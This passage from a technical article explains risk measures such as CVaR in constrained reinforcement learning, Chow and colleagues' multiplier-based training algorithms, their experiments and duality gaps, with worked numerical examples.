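| 1,000 | 20.8 | 10 | 406 |

For continuous costs, CVaR is also the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR, but this does not hold here. The average over all episodes that cost 10 or more is 28, because it includes every episode that costs 10 (8 per cent of all episodes) instead of only the 3 per cent needed to fill the tail. Some authors would write the level of this same tail as α = 0.05.

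Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that needs no sorting of outcomes and works for both kinds of cost:

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / (1 − α) }.

At ν = 10, only the cost of 100 exceeds ν, by 90, so the expected excess is 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 and the expression equals 10 + 1.8/0.05 = 46. At ν = 0 it equals 56, and at ν = 20 it equals 52. Raising ν by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(Z > ν)/(1 − α) from the second. This lowers the total only while more than 5 per cent of outcomes lie above ν, so the minimum is at VaR.

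Every choice of ν gives an upper bound on CVaR, and a policy meets a CVaR limit exactly when some ν brings this bound within the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore search for the policy and ν together. With ν fixed, the constraint is again on an expectation, but of a function of the episode's total cost rather than the total cost itself.

A CVaR limit implies a chance constraint at the same level, because the second term of the formula is never negative and CVaR is therefore at least VaR. If CVaR at 0.95 is at most 46, so is VaR, and no more than 5 per cent of episodes can have a cost above 46. In the example only 2 per cent do. A chance constraint does not imply a CVaR limit, as the row with the worst cost of 1,000 shows. CVaR is also never below the average, so a CVaR limit caps the expected cost, which a VaR limit does not.

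### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 that a sensible measure of risk should have four properties, and they called a measure with all four coherent. For costs, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation: adding a fixed cost c to every outcome adds c to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
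- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four properties, while VaR lacks subadditivity. Take two independent machines, each of which breaks with probability 0.04 at a cost of 100. VaR at 0.95 is 0 for each machine, because each works 96 per cent of the time. But both work at once only 92.16 per cent of the time, so VaR for the pair is 100. A designer who gave each machine its own VaR limit would conclude that the plant is safe when it has nearly an 8 per cent chance of a breakdown. CVaR at 0.95 is 80 for each machine and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Because CVaR is subadditive, limits on the separate machines always add up to a valid limit for the plant.

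Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, add that among risk measures that depend only on the cost's probability distribution, CVaR is the smallest convex one that is never below VaR. A risk measure is convex if the risk of a weighted average of two costs is never more than the same weighted average of their risks. CVaR is therefore the least conservative of these measures for a designer who wants a chance constraint but needs convexity.

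### Other measures of risk

Variance is the oldest alternative. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) points out that it is not coherent and that it depends non-linearly on the units. The variance in the first example is about 200, but it would be about 20,000 if costs were measured in units a tenth as large. Variance also penalises outcomes that are better than expected, as the lecture slides *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* note. A policy that always crashes has a variance of zero, so a variance limit makes sense only alongside a limit on the average.

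The entropic risk measure is (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)], where a larger β > 0 means more aversion to risk. For small β, it is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance. Choosing β is hard because the resulting values are harder to interpret than, for example, the average of the worst 5 per cent. In the first example, the entropic risk is 4.2 at β = 0.01 and 60.9 at β = 0.1. The measure is convex but not coherent, because it does not scale in proportion to cost. At β = 0.01, doubling every cost in the example raises the risk from 4.2 to 13.6.

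Spectral risk measures average all outcomes, giving higher costs at least as much weight as lower ones. Every such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For instance, weighting the plain average (CVaR at level 0) and CVaR at level 0.95 equally gives 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 46 = 24.4. A limit on this combined value restrains ordinary costs as well as the tail.

Optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs) generalise the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For costs, an OCE is

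min over ν of { ν + E[g(Z − ν)] },

where g is a convex, non-decreasing function with g(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if g has a kink there, slopes on either side of 1). Setting g(x) = max(0, x)/(1 − α) gives CVaR, and g(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β gives entropic risk. The average plus half the variance also has this form, but only for costs that never fall more than 1 below their average. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* builds its risk constraints on a similar template with an auxiliary variable, so that one algorithm can handle several measures.

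### Three places to measure risk

A single decision has one random cost, but an episode has many, and a designer must choose where to apply the risk measure. With CVaR the options are:

- Whole-episode risk is the CVaR of the total cost, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …. All the examples so far used this.
- Nested risk applies CVaR again at every step: c₀ + γ CVaR(c₁ + γ CVaR(c₂ + …)), where each CVaR covers only what is still uncertain at that point.
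- Per-stage risk is the CVaR of the cost of a single step, drawn from the occupancy measure. Equivalently, pick a random time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ and look at the cost of that step.

An example by Gagne and Dayan, with their rewards rewritten as costs, shows how the first two differ. An episode ends at no cost with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent reaches a state B, where it chooses between a safe action with a guaranteed cost of 2 and a gamble with a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. There is no discounting, and the level is 0.9.

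Over the whole episode, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes are exactly those that pass through B. Gambling there costs 1.3 on average and playing safe costs 2, so gambling has the lower whole-episode risk. Nested risk first takes the worst 10 per cent of outcomes within B, and then the worst 10 per cent at the start, which leads to B. It is 4 for gambling and 2 for playing safe, so playing safe has the lower nested risk. Only gambling satisfies a limit of 1.5 on whole-episode risk, and only playing safe satisfies a limit of 3 on nested risk.

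Per-stage risk can rank policies differently from both whole-episode and nested risk. Suppose every episode has ten steps, again without discounting, so each step has a tenth of the occupancy measure. A steady policy has a cost of 1 at every step, while a burst policy has a cost of 9 at one step and 0 at the others. Nothing is random, so whole-episode and nested risk both equal the total cost, which is 10 for the steady policy and 9 for the burst policy. But per-stage risk over the worst 10 per cent of steps is 1 for the steady policy and 9 for the burst policy.

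| Policy | Average total | Whole-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR | Per-stage CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble in B | 0.13 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Play safe in B | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Burst | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

(For the first two rows, the per-stage figures treat the episode as two steps with the cost in the second.)

### Changing one's mind halfway

When risk is measured over the whole episode, an agent may abandon its plan on reaching state B. At the start, it plans to gamble there. If it recalculates its risk in B, still at level 0.9, gambling has a risk of 4, so it plays safe instead. Whole-episode risk therefore lacks time consistency, which *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) describes as the requirement that if one course of action is less risky in every situation that can arise at the next step, it should be less risky now. Here, playing safe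 is less risky in B and makes no difference elsewhere, yet it is riskier when measured from the start.

The agent can keep to its plan by changing the level as it goes. Since B makes up the whole original tail, the right level there is 0, which gives the plain average, and gambling has the lower average cost, 1.3 against 2. In general, the right action depends on what has happened so far, so the agent needs a record of its past costs. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) extends this idea by constructing, for a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time consistent.

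Nested risk is time consistent by design, and its step-by-step form allows the recursions that standard reinforcement learning uses, but its caution compounds from one step to the next. Gagne and Dayan extend the example with a chain of unlikely events after B that ends in a cost of 7 with probability 1 in 10,000. At level 0.9, the nested agent would rather accept a certain cost of 6 at the start, because each of the four steps leading to the 7 is among the worst 10 per cent of outcomes at that point. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) remarks that nested measures are typically hard to interpret. A limit of 3 on a nested CVaR, for example, does not correspond to any simple statement about what share of episodes costs how much.

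Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write that the nested and whole-episode versions of an OCE coincide when there is no discounting. This claim is too broad, because CVaR is an OCE and its two versions differ in the example with B, which has no discounting. The claim does hold for entropic risk, because the exponential of the total cost is the product of the exponentials of the costs at each step. With discounting, the two versions can differ even for entropic risk, as their own example shows. Every second step, an agent chooses between a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each choice counts a quarter as much as the one before. With β = 1, the nested agent always takes the safer gamble. The whole-episode agent takes it once and then always takes the riskier one, because the later stakes are too small for the extra risk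 to outweigh the higher average reward.

### Which one to use

Whole-episode risk suits harm that accumulates and falls on one person or firm, such as a patient's exposure to a drug or a fund's loss over a year. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) argues that people usually care about whole-episode risk, and that nested risk is short-sighted and hard to estimate in practice. Nested risk is easiest to justify when the decision-maker will reassess the danger at every step and must not abandon its plan. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses nested coherent measures for the constraints as well as the objective, though its optimisation problem gives only a bound on the best achievable value.

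Per-stage risk suits limits that apply at every moment, such as a speed limit. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, give the example of a bank that must monitor its trading positions daily. They measure the variance of single-step rewards, and describe two policies whose gains and losses cancel out over time. The variance of the total is zero for both, but the single-step variance of one is 100 times that of the other.

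Per-stage risk ignores how the costs of different steps are related. Suppose each of ten steps has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. If the costs are independent, the worst 10 per cent of episodes have an average total cost of about 2.8. If a single draw at the start determines whether all ten steps are costly, that average is 10. The per-stage CVaR at level 0.9 is 1 in both cases.

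A per-stage limit still gives some protection against risk over the whole episode. Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the discounted total is at most the per-stage variance divided by (1 − γ)², and Bonetti, Bisi and Restelli (2023), in *Risk-averse optimization of reward-based coherent risk measures*, prove similar bounds for coherent measures. For CVaR over ten undiscounted steps, the whole-episode risk is at most ten times the per-stage risk. This bound is exact for the steady policy, but for the burst it gives 90 when the whole-episode CVaR is only 9.

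In a whole-episode measure, discounting shrinks the size of a late cost. In a per-stage measure, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* explains, it shrinks the probability of drawing that step but not the cost itself. At γ = 0.99, a crash that costs 100 at step 300 adds only 4.9 to the discounted total, so a whole-episode limit of 5 would permit it even if it happened in every episode. The per-stage CVaR over the worst 0.1 per cent of steps would then be at least 49.

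## How are percentile constraints trained with multipliers?

For a fixed threshold ν in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, a CVaR limit on an episode's total cost Z becomes a limit on an average, which can be added to the objective with a multiplier. The algorithm must then find the policy, threshold and multiplier together.

### From tables to policy gradients

Vivek Borkar and Rahul Jain's *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2014) uses dynamic programming to limit the average cost in the tail. Bochman's *Risk-constrained Markov decision processes* (2024) summarises the 2010 conference version, which has three nested loops. The innermost loop works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for every combination of state and cost so far. The middle loop raises the threshold if the chance of exceeding it is larger than the tail share, and lowers it otherwise. The outer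 loop raises the multiplier while the average cost in the tail is over the limit.

The innermost loop computes an integral over next states and running costs at every step, so the method suits only small problems. Borkar and Jain also sketched a variant that learns from samples and proved that it converges to the optimal policy. Such convergence depends on a global saddle point, which may not exist under a risk constraint.

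Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, kept the threshold, the multiplier and the running cost, but replaced the table with a policy with parameters θ. Their method updates all the unknowns in small steps during one run, and uses the same cost as both the objective and the constrained quantity. A year later, Chow and colleagues separated the two, so that a designer can cap the tail of one quantity while optimising another. They also added chance constraints, and dropped a second critic that the 2014 paper had used for the constraint, because it added approximation error and slowed convergence.

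### The Lagrangian and its three slopes

The problem is to maximise R(π) subject to CVaR(Z) ≤ d at level α, where Z is the discounted total cost of an episode. With the threshold, the Lagrangian is

L(π, ν, λ) = R(π) − λ ( ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / (1 − α) − d ).

The policy and ν both try to make L large, and λ tries to make it small. At each iteration, the algorithm runs N episodes with the current policy and uses them to estimate three slopes:

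- For the policy, each episode has a score equal to its reward minus λ max(0, Z − ν)/(1 − α). The update makes the actions of high-scoring episodes more likely.
- For the threshold, the slope is λ( P(Z ≥ ν)/(1 − α) − 1 ). The threshold rises while more than a share 1 − α of episodes reach it, and falls when fewer do.
- For the multiplier, the update adds a small multiple of ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)]/(1 − α) − d, the estimated excess over the limit.

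In the earlier example, Z is 0, 10 or 100 with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. At level 0.95 and ν = 5, Z reaches the threshold in 10 per cent of episodes, twice the 5 per cent tail share, so the slope is λ and ν rises. At ν = 20, Z reaches it in only 2 per cent of episodes, so the slope is −0.6λ and ν falls. The threshold ν settles at 10, which is the VaR.

An episode that costs 10 then has no penalty, while one that costs 100 has a penalty of 20 × 90λ = 1,800λ. Only one episode in fifty costs that much, and a batch of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none. The policy therefore learns about the tail from a few episodes with very large penalties, so the algorithm needs large batches.

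The threshold ν stops moving when λ = 0, because λ multiplies the gradient with respect to ν. This is harmless because a misplaced ν can only overestimate CVaR, so if the estimate is within the limit, the policy's true CVaR is too. If the estimate exceeds the limit, λ rises and ν starts to move again.

### Three speeds

Chow and colleagues give the threshold ν the largest steps, the policy smaller ones and the multiplier λ the smallest. The step sizes satisfy the two-timescale conditions, so the ratio of each step size to the next larger one goes to zero. The threshold therefore tracks the VaR of the current policy, the policy adapts to the current λ, and the updates to λ use a nearly correct CVaR estimate.

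If ν lagged behind, λ could move in the wrong direction. In the example, the CVaR is 46, but the estimate at ν = 0 is 56. With a limit of 50, leaving ν at 0 would increase λ even though the policy already satisfies the constraint.

Step sizes of k^(−0.6) for the threshold, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier meet the conditions. The theory relies on the separation between these step sizes, which grows very slowly. After 100,000 iterations, the threshold's step is 10 times the policy's and 100 times the multiplier's. Adding a critic requires a fourth step size that shrinks more slowly than the other three. The exponents must be above 0.5 and at most 1, so with four evenly spaced exponents, neighbouring step sizes differ by a factor of less than 7 after 100,000 iterations.

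### When the multiplier reaches its ceiling

The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and a ceiling λ_max. As with any capped multiplier, if λ settles at the ceiling, the policy may still exceed the constraint limit. Chow and colleagues call this a spurious fixed point. Whenever λ is at the ceiling, their algorithm doubles λ_max and continues.

They argue that the doubling must end if the problem is feasible, since a multiplier that grew forever would mean that no policy can meet the limit. This argument fails when the search for a policy is only local. In the two-action example with one step per episode and a limit of 0.3 on CVaR at level 0.95, the CVaR is 20p for p up to 0.05, so the best feasible policy goes fast with probability 0.015.

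Suppose training starts at p = 0.5. The worst 5 per cent of episodes then all cost 1, so VaR and CVaR are both 1, and ν settles at 1. No episode costs more than ν, so none is penalised, and the policy moves to "always fast" however large λ is. The multiplier keeps rising and its ceiling keeps doubling, although "always slow" is well within the limit. Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of the cost is feasible, which would exclude this case, but Chow and colleagues do not.

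### Chance constraints need no threshold

For a chance constraint, Chow and colleagues require P(Z ≥ d) ≤ 1 − α. The designer supplies the cost level d, so there is no ν to find:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ ( P(Z ≥ d) − (1 − α) ).

Every episode whose cost reaches d receives a penalty of λ, however far the cost exceeds d. With d = 10 and λ = 1, episodes with costs of 10, 100 and 1,000 each receive a penalty of 1. Under a CVaR limit at level 0.95 with ν = 10 and the same λ, the penalties would be 0, 1,800 and 19,800. The multiplier update compares the share of episodes that reach d with the tolerance, so if 8 per cent reach it and the tolerance is 5 per cent, λ rises by 0.03 times its step size. The method without a critic needs only two update speeds.

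A failure probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the two-action example with d = 1, this probability equals p, and any λ above 1 lowers p from any starting point. The trap in the CVaR version disappears because every failure now adds a penalty, even when all failures have the same cost.

Chow and colleagues leave out discounting for chance constraints because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. They discount in the CVaR version because many financial and marketing applications put more weight on current costs than on future ones. Either method works with or without discounting.

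### Why the policy must know the cost so far

A policy can ignore the past under a limit on the average cost, but usually not under a limit on the tail of the total cost. Suppose an episode begins with a cost of 5 or 0, with equal probability and outside the agent's control. The agent then chooses between "fast", which has reward 1 and cost 5, and "slow", which has no reward or cost. There is no discounting, and the CVaR of the total cost at level 0.95 may not exceed 5.

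An agent that remembers the first cost goes fast only if that cost was 0. Its total cost is then always 5, which meets the limit, and its average reward is 0.5. An agent without this memory must go fast with the same probability p whatever the first cost was. Its total cost is 10 with probability p/2, and for small p its CVaR is 5 + 50p. Any p above 0 therefore breaks the limit, so this agent can never go fast and its reward is 0. If the limit of 5 applied to the average cost, both agents could go fast half the time and earn 0.5.

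Chow and colleagues cite a result by Bäuerle and Ott that an optimal policy can depend on only the time, the current state and the discounted cost so far, rather than the full history. They also state that this policy can be deterministic, but a constrained problem may require a randomized one. In the two-action example with the CVaR limit of 0.3, the best policy goes fast with probability 0.015, and the only deterministic policy within the limit earns nothing. An optimal policy for the Lagrangian at fixed λ and ν can be deterministic.

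### Turning the tail into a terminal cost

To give the policy this memory, Chow and colleagues add a number s to the state. It starts at s₀ = ν and changes with each cost c:

sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ − cₜ) / γ.

The number s is the allowance left before the episode's cost reaches the threshold. Dividing by γ expresses it in the units of the next step, when a cost of 1 counts for less. After T steps,

s_T = (ν − Z) / γᵀ,

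so the final allowance is negative exactly when the total cost exceeds ν. The agent receives its usual reward at every step and pays a terminal cost of λ max(0, −s_T)/(1 − α). Discounting this by γᵀ gives λ max(0, Z − ν)/(1 − α), the penalty in the Lagrangian.

The next table follows the fast-or-slow example with ν = 5.

| First cost | Allowance before the choice | Choice | Final allowance | Terminal cost |
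|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | fast | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | slow | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | fast | −5 | 100λ |

Going fast after a first cost of 5 gains a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 100λ. When λ is above 0.01, the best policy in the enlarged problem therefore goes fast only if the first cost was 0.

The enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the next state and allowance depend only on the current ones and the action. A critic can therefore learn its values with the usual recursion, and the algorithm can update the policy after every step instead of after a batch of whole episodes. This reduces the variance of the updates, which can be high when episodes are long. For a chance constraint, the allowance starts at d and the terminal cost is λ if the final allowance is zero or less.

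The critic can also move the threshold. Each episode starts with the allowance ν, so the critic's value V̂(x₀, ν) for the starting state x₀ contains the effect of ν on the rest of the episode. The algorithm evaluates the critic at two nearby thresholds and estimates the slope of L as

( V̂(x₀, ν + Δ) − V̂(x₀, ν − Δ) ) / (2Δ) − λ.

This is the perturbation method that Bhatnagar used for policy parameters, applied to the single number ν, and it allows ν to change at every step. A second version of the actor-critic algorithm updates ν only when the episode ends, based on whether the allowance has run out, so the critic's errors don't affect this update.

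*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* also uses the extra variable ν with other risk measures. A per-stage limit like the one it studies needs no allowance, because the agent can compute each step's excess over ν from that step's cost alone.

### What the theorem guarantees

Chow and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the policies converge to a locally optimal policy of the constrained problem. For the version that learns from whole episodes, they assume that:

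- every episode ends within a fixed number of steps under every policy, which a time-out ensures;
- some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit;
- the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters θ;
- the step sizes meet the conditions above.

The proof treats the variables in order, from the fastest to update to the slowest. With the policy and λ fixed, L is concave in ν, so ν converges to a value that maximizes L. With only λ fixed, the policy improves until no small change increases L. The envelope theorem then shows that λ follows gradient descent on the resulting function. If λ converges to a value below its upper bound, the policy satisfies the constraint and complementary slackness holds, so the point of convergence is a local saddle point. The argument does not cover the trap described above, because λ never converges there.

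The proof also treats every stationary point of the policy update as a local optimum. It supposes that a better policy exists nearby, starts the update from that policy and assumes that the update returns to the original stationary point. The update might go elsewhere, so the argument does not rule out a saddle point in θ, where the policy is best in some directions and worst in others. The theorem gives no convergence rate either.

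The actor-critic versions further assume that the critic's error vanishes as training continues. Because the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, those features must be able to represent the values exactly in the limit. With the perturbation method, the error must also shrink faster than Δ, since an error of 0.01 in the critic can shift the estimated slope by 0.1 when Δ = 0.1.

The discounted versions must also draw samples from the discounted occupancy measure. An agent that follows its policy visits late states too often to match this measure. Chow and colleagues point out that other discounted actor-critic methods have the same problem, and they leave a proof for ordinary sampling to future work. Their chance-constrained version avoids the problem because it has no discounting.

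### A test on when to buy

In the first experiment, a buyer must purchase a good within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95. The buyer minimises the average total cost subject to either a CVaR of at most 3 at level 0.95 or a probability of at most 5 per cent that the cost reaches 3.

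Chow and colleagues set the number of sample episodes to 500,000, of which about 25,000 fall in the worst 5 per cent. They then ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes:

| Method | Constraint | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
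| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, perturbation | CVaR | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, end of episode | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All five constrained policies meet their own limits. The two unconstrained policies would break both limits. The chance-constrained actor-critic policy has a CVaR of 4.006, which its constraint permits.

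The CVaR limit raised the mean cost by 70 per cent for the policy gradient but by only 19 per cent for the actor-critic method with perturbation. Both policies are feasible for the same problem, so the policy gradient stopped far from the optimum. Its lack of memory of past costs cannot explain the gap, because the buyer pays only the waiting fee until the purchase. The state already includes the time, so the cost so far adds no information.

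The chance-constrained actor-critic policy is also suboptimal. The two CVaR-constrained actor-critic policies have a much lower mean cost, and they satisfy the chance constraint too because their CVaR is below 3.

None of the CVaR-constrained policies reaches the CVaR limit of 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima, and suggest combining a risk-neutral policy with a risk-averse one until the CVaR reaches the limit. Mixing the two policy-gradient solutions would help only partly. The CVaR of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, so the risk-neutral policy can have a weight of at most 41 per cent. The mean cost then stays above 1.66, compared with 1.326 for the actor-critic method.

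The published settings cannot produce these results. As printed, the buyer pays the larger of 5 and the current price, so every policy's total cost exceeds 3.07 and none can meet the CVaR limit. If the buyer instead pays the smaller amount, buying immediately at the starting price of 1 costs exactly 1 with no risk, which is better than every result in the table. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the constrained methods reduce tail costs, but it cannot show how close any of them came to the best policy.

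### A test on advertising

In the second experiment, an agent chooses which of four classes of advertisement to show a website visitor over 15 steps. Adobe built the simulator from data from a Fortune 50 company's website, and it represents each visitor with 31 numbers. The return is the number of clicks, discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step. Chow and colleagues required a CVaR of at least 0.12 clicks, which they describe as a limit on the worst-case returns, and used a million sample episodes.

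| Method | CVaR limit | Mean return | Standard deviation | CVaR of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | no | 0.396 | 1.898 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient | yes | 0.287 | 0.914 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic | no | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 |
| Actor-critic | yes | 0.253 | 0.634 | 0.137 |

Both constrained policies met the limit and, unlike in the buying problem, came close to using all of it. The constraint lowered the mean return by 28 per cent for the policy gradient method and by 56 per cent for the actor-critic method, which went from having the higher mean return of the two to having the lower.

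The CVaR figures cannot be averages over the worst 5 per cent of visitors, although the stated level implies that they are. A visitor who clicks even once has a discounted return of at least 0.75. If the worst 5 per cent averaged 0.126, fewer than 5 per cent of visitors would never click, and the mean return would be above 0.71 instead of 0.287.

The figures fit an average over the worst 95 per cent, or everyone except the best 5 per cent. The same slip appears in the paper's text, which describes CVaR as the average over the worst share α, although its formula uses 1 − α. On this reading, the unconstrained actor-critic policy earned all its clicks from at most 5 per cent of visitors, who averaged about 11.6 discounted clicks each out of a possible 13.1. With the constraint, the best 5 per cent averaged about 2.5, and the other visitors clicked more. The constraint spread clicks over more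 visitors, but most still never clicked, so it did not guarantee a minimum for the worst cases.

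## Does duality survive when the constraint is on risk?

When the constraint is on average cost, the proof that the dual optimum equals the best feasible reward relies on the fact that if an agent randomises between two policies, its average cost is the weighted average of the two policies' costs. The CVaR of such a mixture is generally not the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, so the same proof does not carry over to a CVaR limit.

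### Averaging costs and mixing policies

Suppose one policy always costs 0 and another always costs 1. Their CVaRs at level 0.5, the average cost over the worst half of outcomes, are 0 and 1. If the costs came from two investments, an investor could put half the money in each. Every outcome would then cost 0.5, so the CVaR would be 0.5. But an agent that flips a coin between the two policies has a cost of 1 in half of its episodes. Those episodes are the worst half, so its CVaR is 1.

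CVaR is convex when costs are averaged outcome by outcome, as the investor does. The coin flip mixes the probability distributions, and CVaR is concave under mixing, so the mixture's CVaR is never lower than the weighted average of the individual CVaRs.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula expresses CVaR as the minimum of an upper bound over thresholds ν. For a fixed ν, the bound is an expectation, so its value for a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of its values for each. But the minimizing ν can differ between the policies, and the mixture has to use one ν for both, so its CVaR can exceed the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs.

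CVaR's convexity makes it attractive as a risk measure but does not ensure strong duality. An equal mixture of the best policies for two CVaR limits achieves the average of their rewards, but its CVaR can exceed the average of the limits. The best achievable reward therefore need not be a concave function of the limit, so there can be a duality gap.

### Constraints that still behave like averages

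Chance constraints avoid this problem. If a fair coin flip chooses between a policy that fails in 4 per cent of episodes and one that fails in 10 per cent, the resulting policy fails in 7 per cent. A VaR limit therefore has better duality properties than a CVaR limit, even though VaR is not coherent, provided that the multiplier is applied to the failure probability and not to VaR itself.

With the augmented state, a failure can be treated as an ordinary terminal cost. Chow and colleagues note that the running allowance takes only finitely many values if states and actions are finite and episodes have a maximum length. The problem is then a finite linear program, which has no duality gap if a feasible policy exists.

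A duality gap can arise if the agent has no record of its past cost. Suppose it chooses between "fast" and "slow" twice, without discounting. Each fast choice has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, each slow choice has neither, and the total cost may reach 1 in at most half of the episodes. With a record, the agent can flip a coin for the first choice and repeat that choice at the second step, which earns 1 on average. Without a record, the two choices are independent, and the best policy goes fast with probability 0.29 each time, which earns 0.59 on average. The dual optimum is 1 in both cases, so removing the record creates a gap of 0.41.

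With ν fixed, a CVaR constraint is also a limit on an expected terminal cost, so strong duality holds for each fixed ν under the same conditions as for an average cost.

### A gap in the two-action example

When ν is free, even the two-action example has a duality gap. The counterexample below is an original calculation, not a published result, but it is short enough to check by hand.

Each episode has one step, and CVaR at level 0.5 may not exceed 0.5. If the agent goes fast with probability p, its CVaR is min(1, 2p), so the best feasible policy has p = 0.25 and a reward of 0.25. The Lagrangian is

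L(p, λ) = p − λ (min(1, 2p) − 0.5).

CVaR reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5, so going fast more often than that adds reward without increasing CVaR. For any λ, the Lagrangian is therefore largest either at p = 0, where it equals 0.5λ, or at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5λ. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5, so the dual optimum is 0.5, twice the best feasible reward.

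Fixing ν at 0 changes the Lagrangian to p − λ(2p − 0.5), which is linear in p. The risk term for "always fast" is now 2 instead of its true CVaR of 1, so going fast more often always increases the risk term. The dual optimum falls to 0.25, at λ = 0.5, and the duality gap closes.

| Multiplier λ | Dual function, ν free | Dual function, ν = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
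| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Slater's condition holds because "always slow" has a CVaR of 0, yet the gap remains. Adding the irrelevant sensor reading from the earlier example would not close it, because a rule based on the reading produces the same cost distribution as a coin flip.

The duality gap grows as the constraint is placed on rarer events. At level α with a limit d between 0 and 1, the best feasible reward is (1 − α)d, while the dual optimum is d. With α = 0.95 and d = 0.3, the best feasible reward is 0.015 and the dual optimum is 0.3, which is 20 times as large.

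A guarantee on the average CVaR of the policies also doesn't bound the CVaR of their mixture. If each iteration plays the best response to the current λ, the run ends up playing "always fast" half the time and "always slow" the other half, with λ close to 1. The average of the policies' CVaRs is 0.5, exactly at the limit. But a mixture policy that draws one of them for each episode has a CVaR of 1, twice the limit.

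A local saddle point still exists at p = 0.25 and λ = 0.5. When λ = 0.5, every policy with p up to 0.5 has a Lagrangian of 0.25, so no small change of policy improves it. The Lagrangian at p = 0.25 is also 0.25 for every λ, so changing λ cannot lower it. This is not a global saddle point, because "always fast" has a Lagrangian of 0.75 at λ = 0.5. No global saddle point exists, since one would imply a zero duality gap, so Borkar and Jain's optimality result does not apply. Chow and colleagues' theory concerns only local saddle points, and it still allows an algorithm to find the best feasible policy.

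### Choosing the threshold last

The two dual values come from the same Lagrangian, with the optimisations in a different order:

min over λ of { max over π and ν of L } = 0.5,

max over ν of { min over λ of { max over π of L } } = 0.25.

The second value cannot exceed the first, and it equals the best feasible reward whenever the problems with fixed ν have no duality gap. In that case, a designer can keep the CVaR constraint and get an exact dual by making the search over ν outermost.

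In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee and colleagues build a method on this order. They measure risk per stage and give each risk-averse objective or constraint its own threshold. They call the approach a partial Lagrangian relaxation because it swaps the order of optimization over the policy and the multiplier but leaves the optimization over the thresholds outside.

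The proof that the relaxation is exact needs a constraint qualification. The best threshold must lie in an interval where, for every threshold, some policy strictly satisfies the fixed-threshold constraint. In the two-action example, the best threshold is 0, and the interval from 0 to 0.4 qualifies because "always slow" strictly satisfies the constraint as long as ν is below 0.5.

The condition can fail in simple problems. Suppose there is a third action, "steady", with a reward of 0.3 and a certain cost of 0.5. Always choosing "steady" is now optimal, with a CVaR exactly at the limit, but it is feasible only at ν = 0.5. No policy strictly satisfies the constraint at that threshold, although "always slow" satisfies the original constraint by a wide margin. The best reward at every other threshold is at most 0.25, so a grid search that omits 0.5 would lose reward. With finitely many states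 and actions, linear programming duality ensures that each fixed-threshold problem has no duality gap even without a strictly feasible policy, but it does not make the best threshold easier to find.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Lee and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Train the policy with a standard algorithm, here PPO, on the reward r − λ(ν + max(0, c − ν)/(1 − α) − d), with ν and λ fixed.
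2. Run the new policy for a batch of episodes.
3. Use the batch to take one gradient step on λ and one on ν.

At the end, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen iteration.

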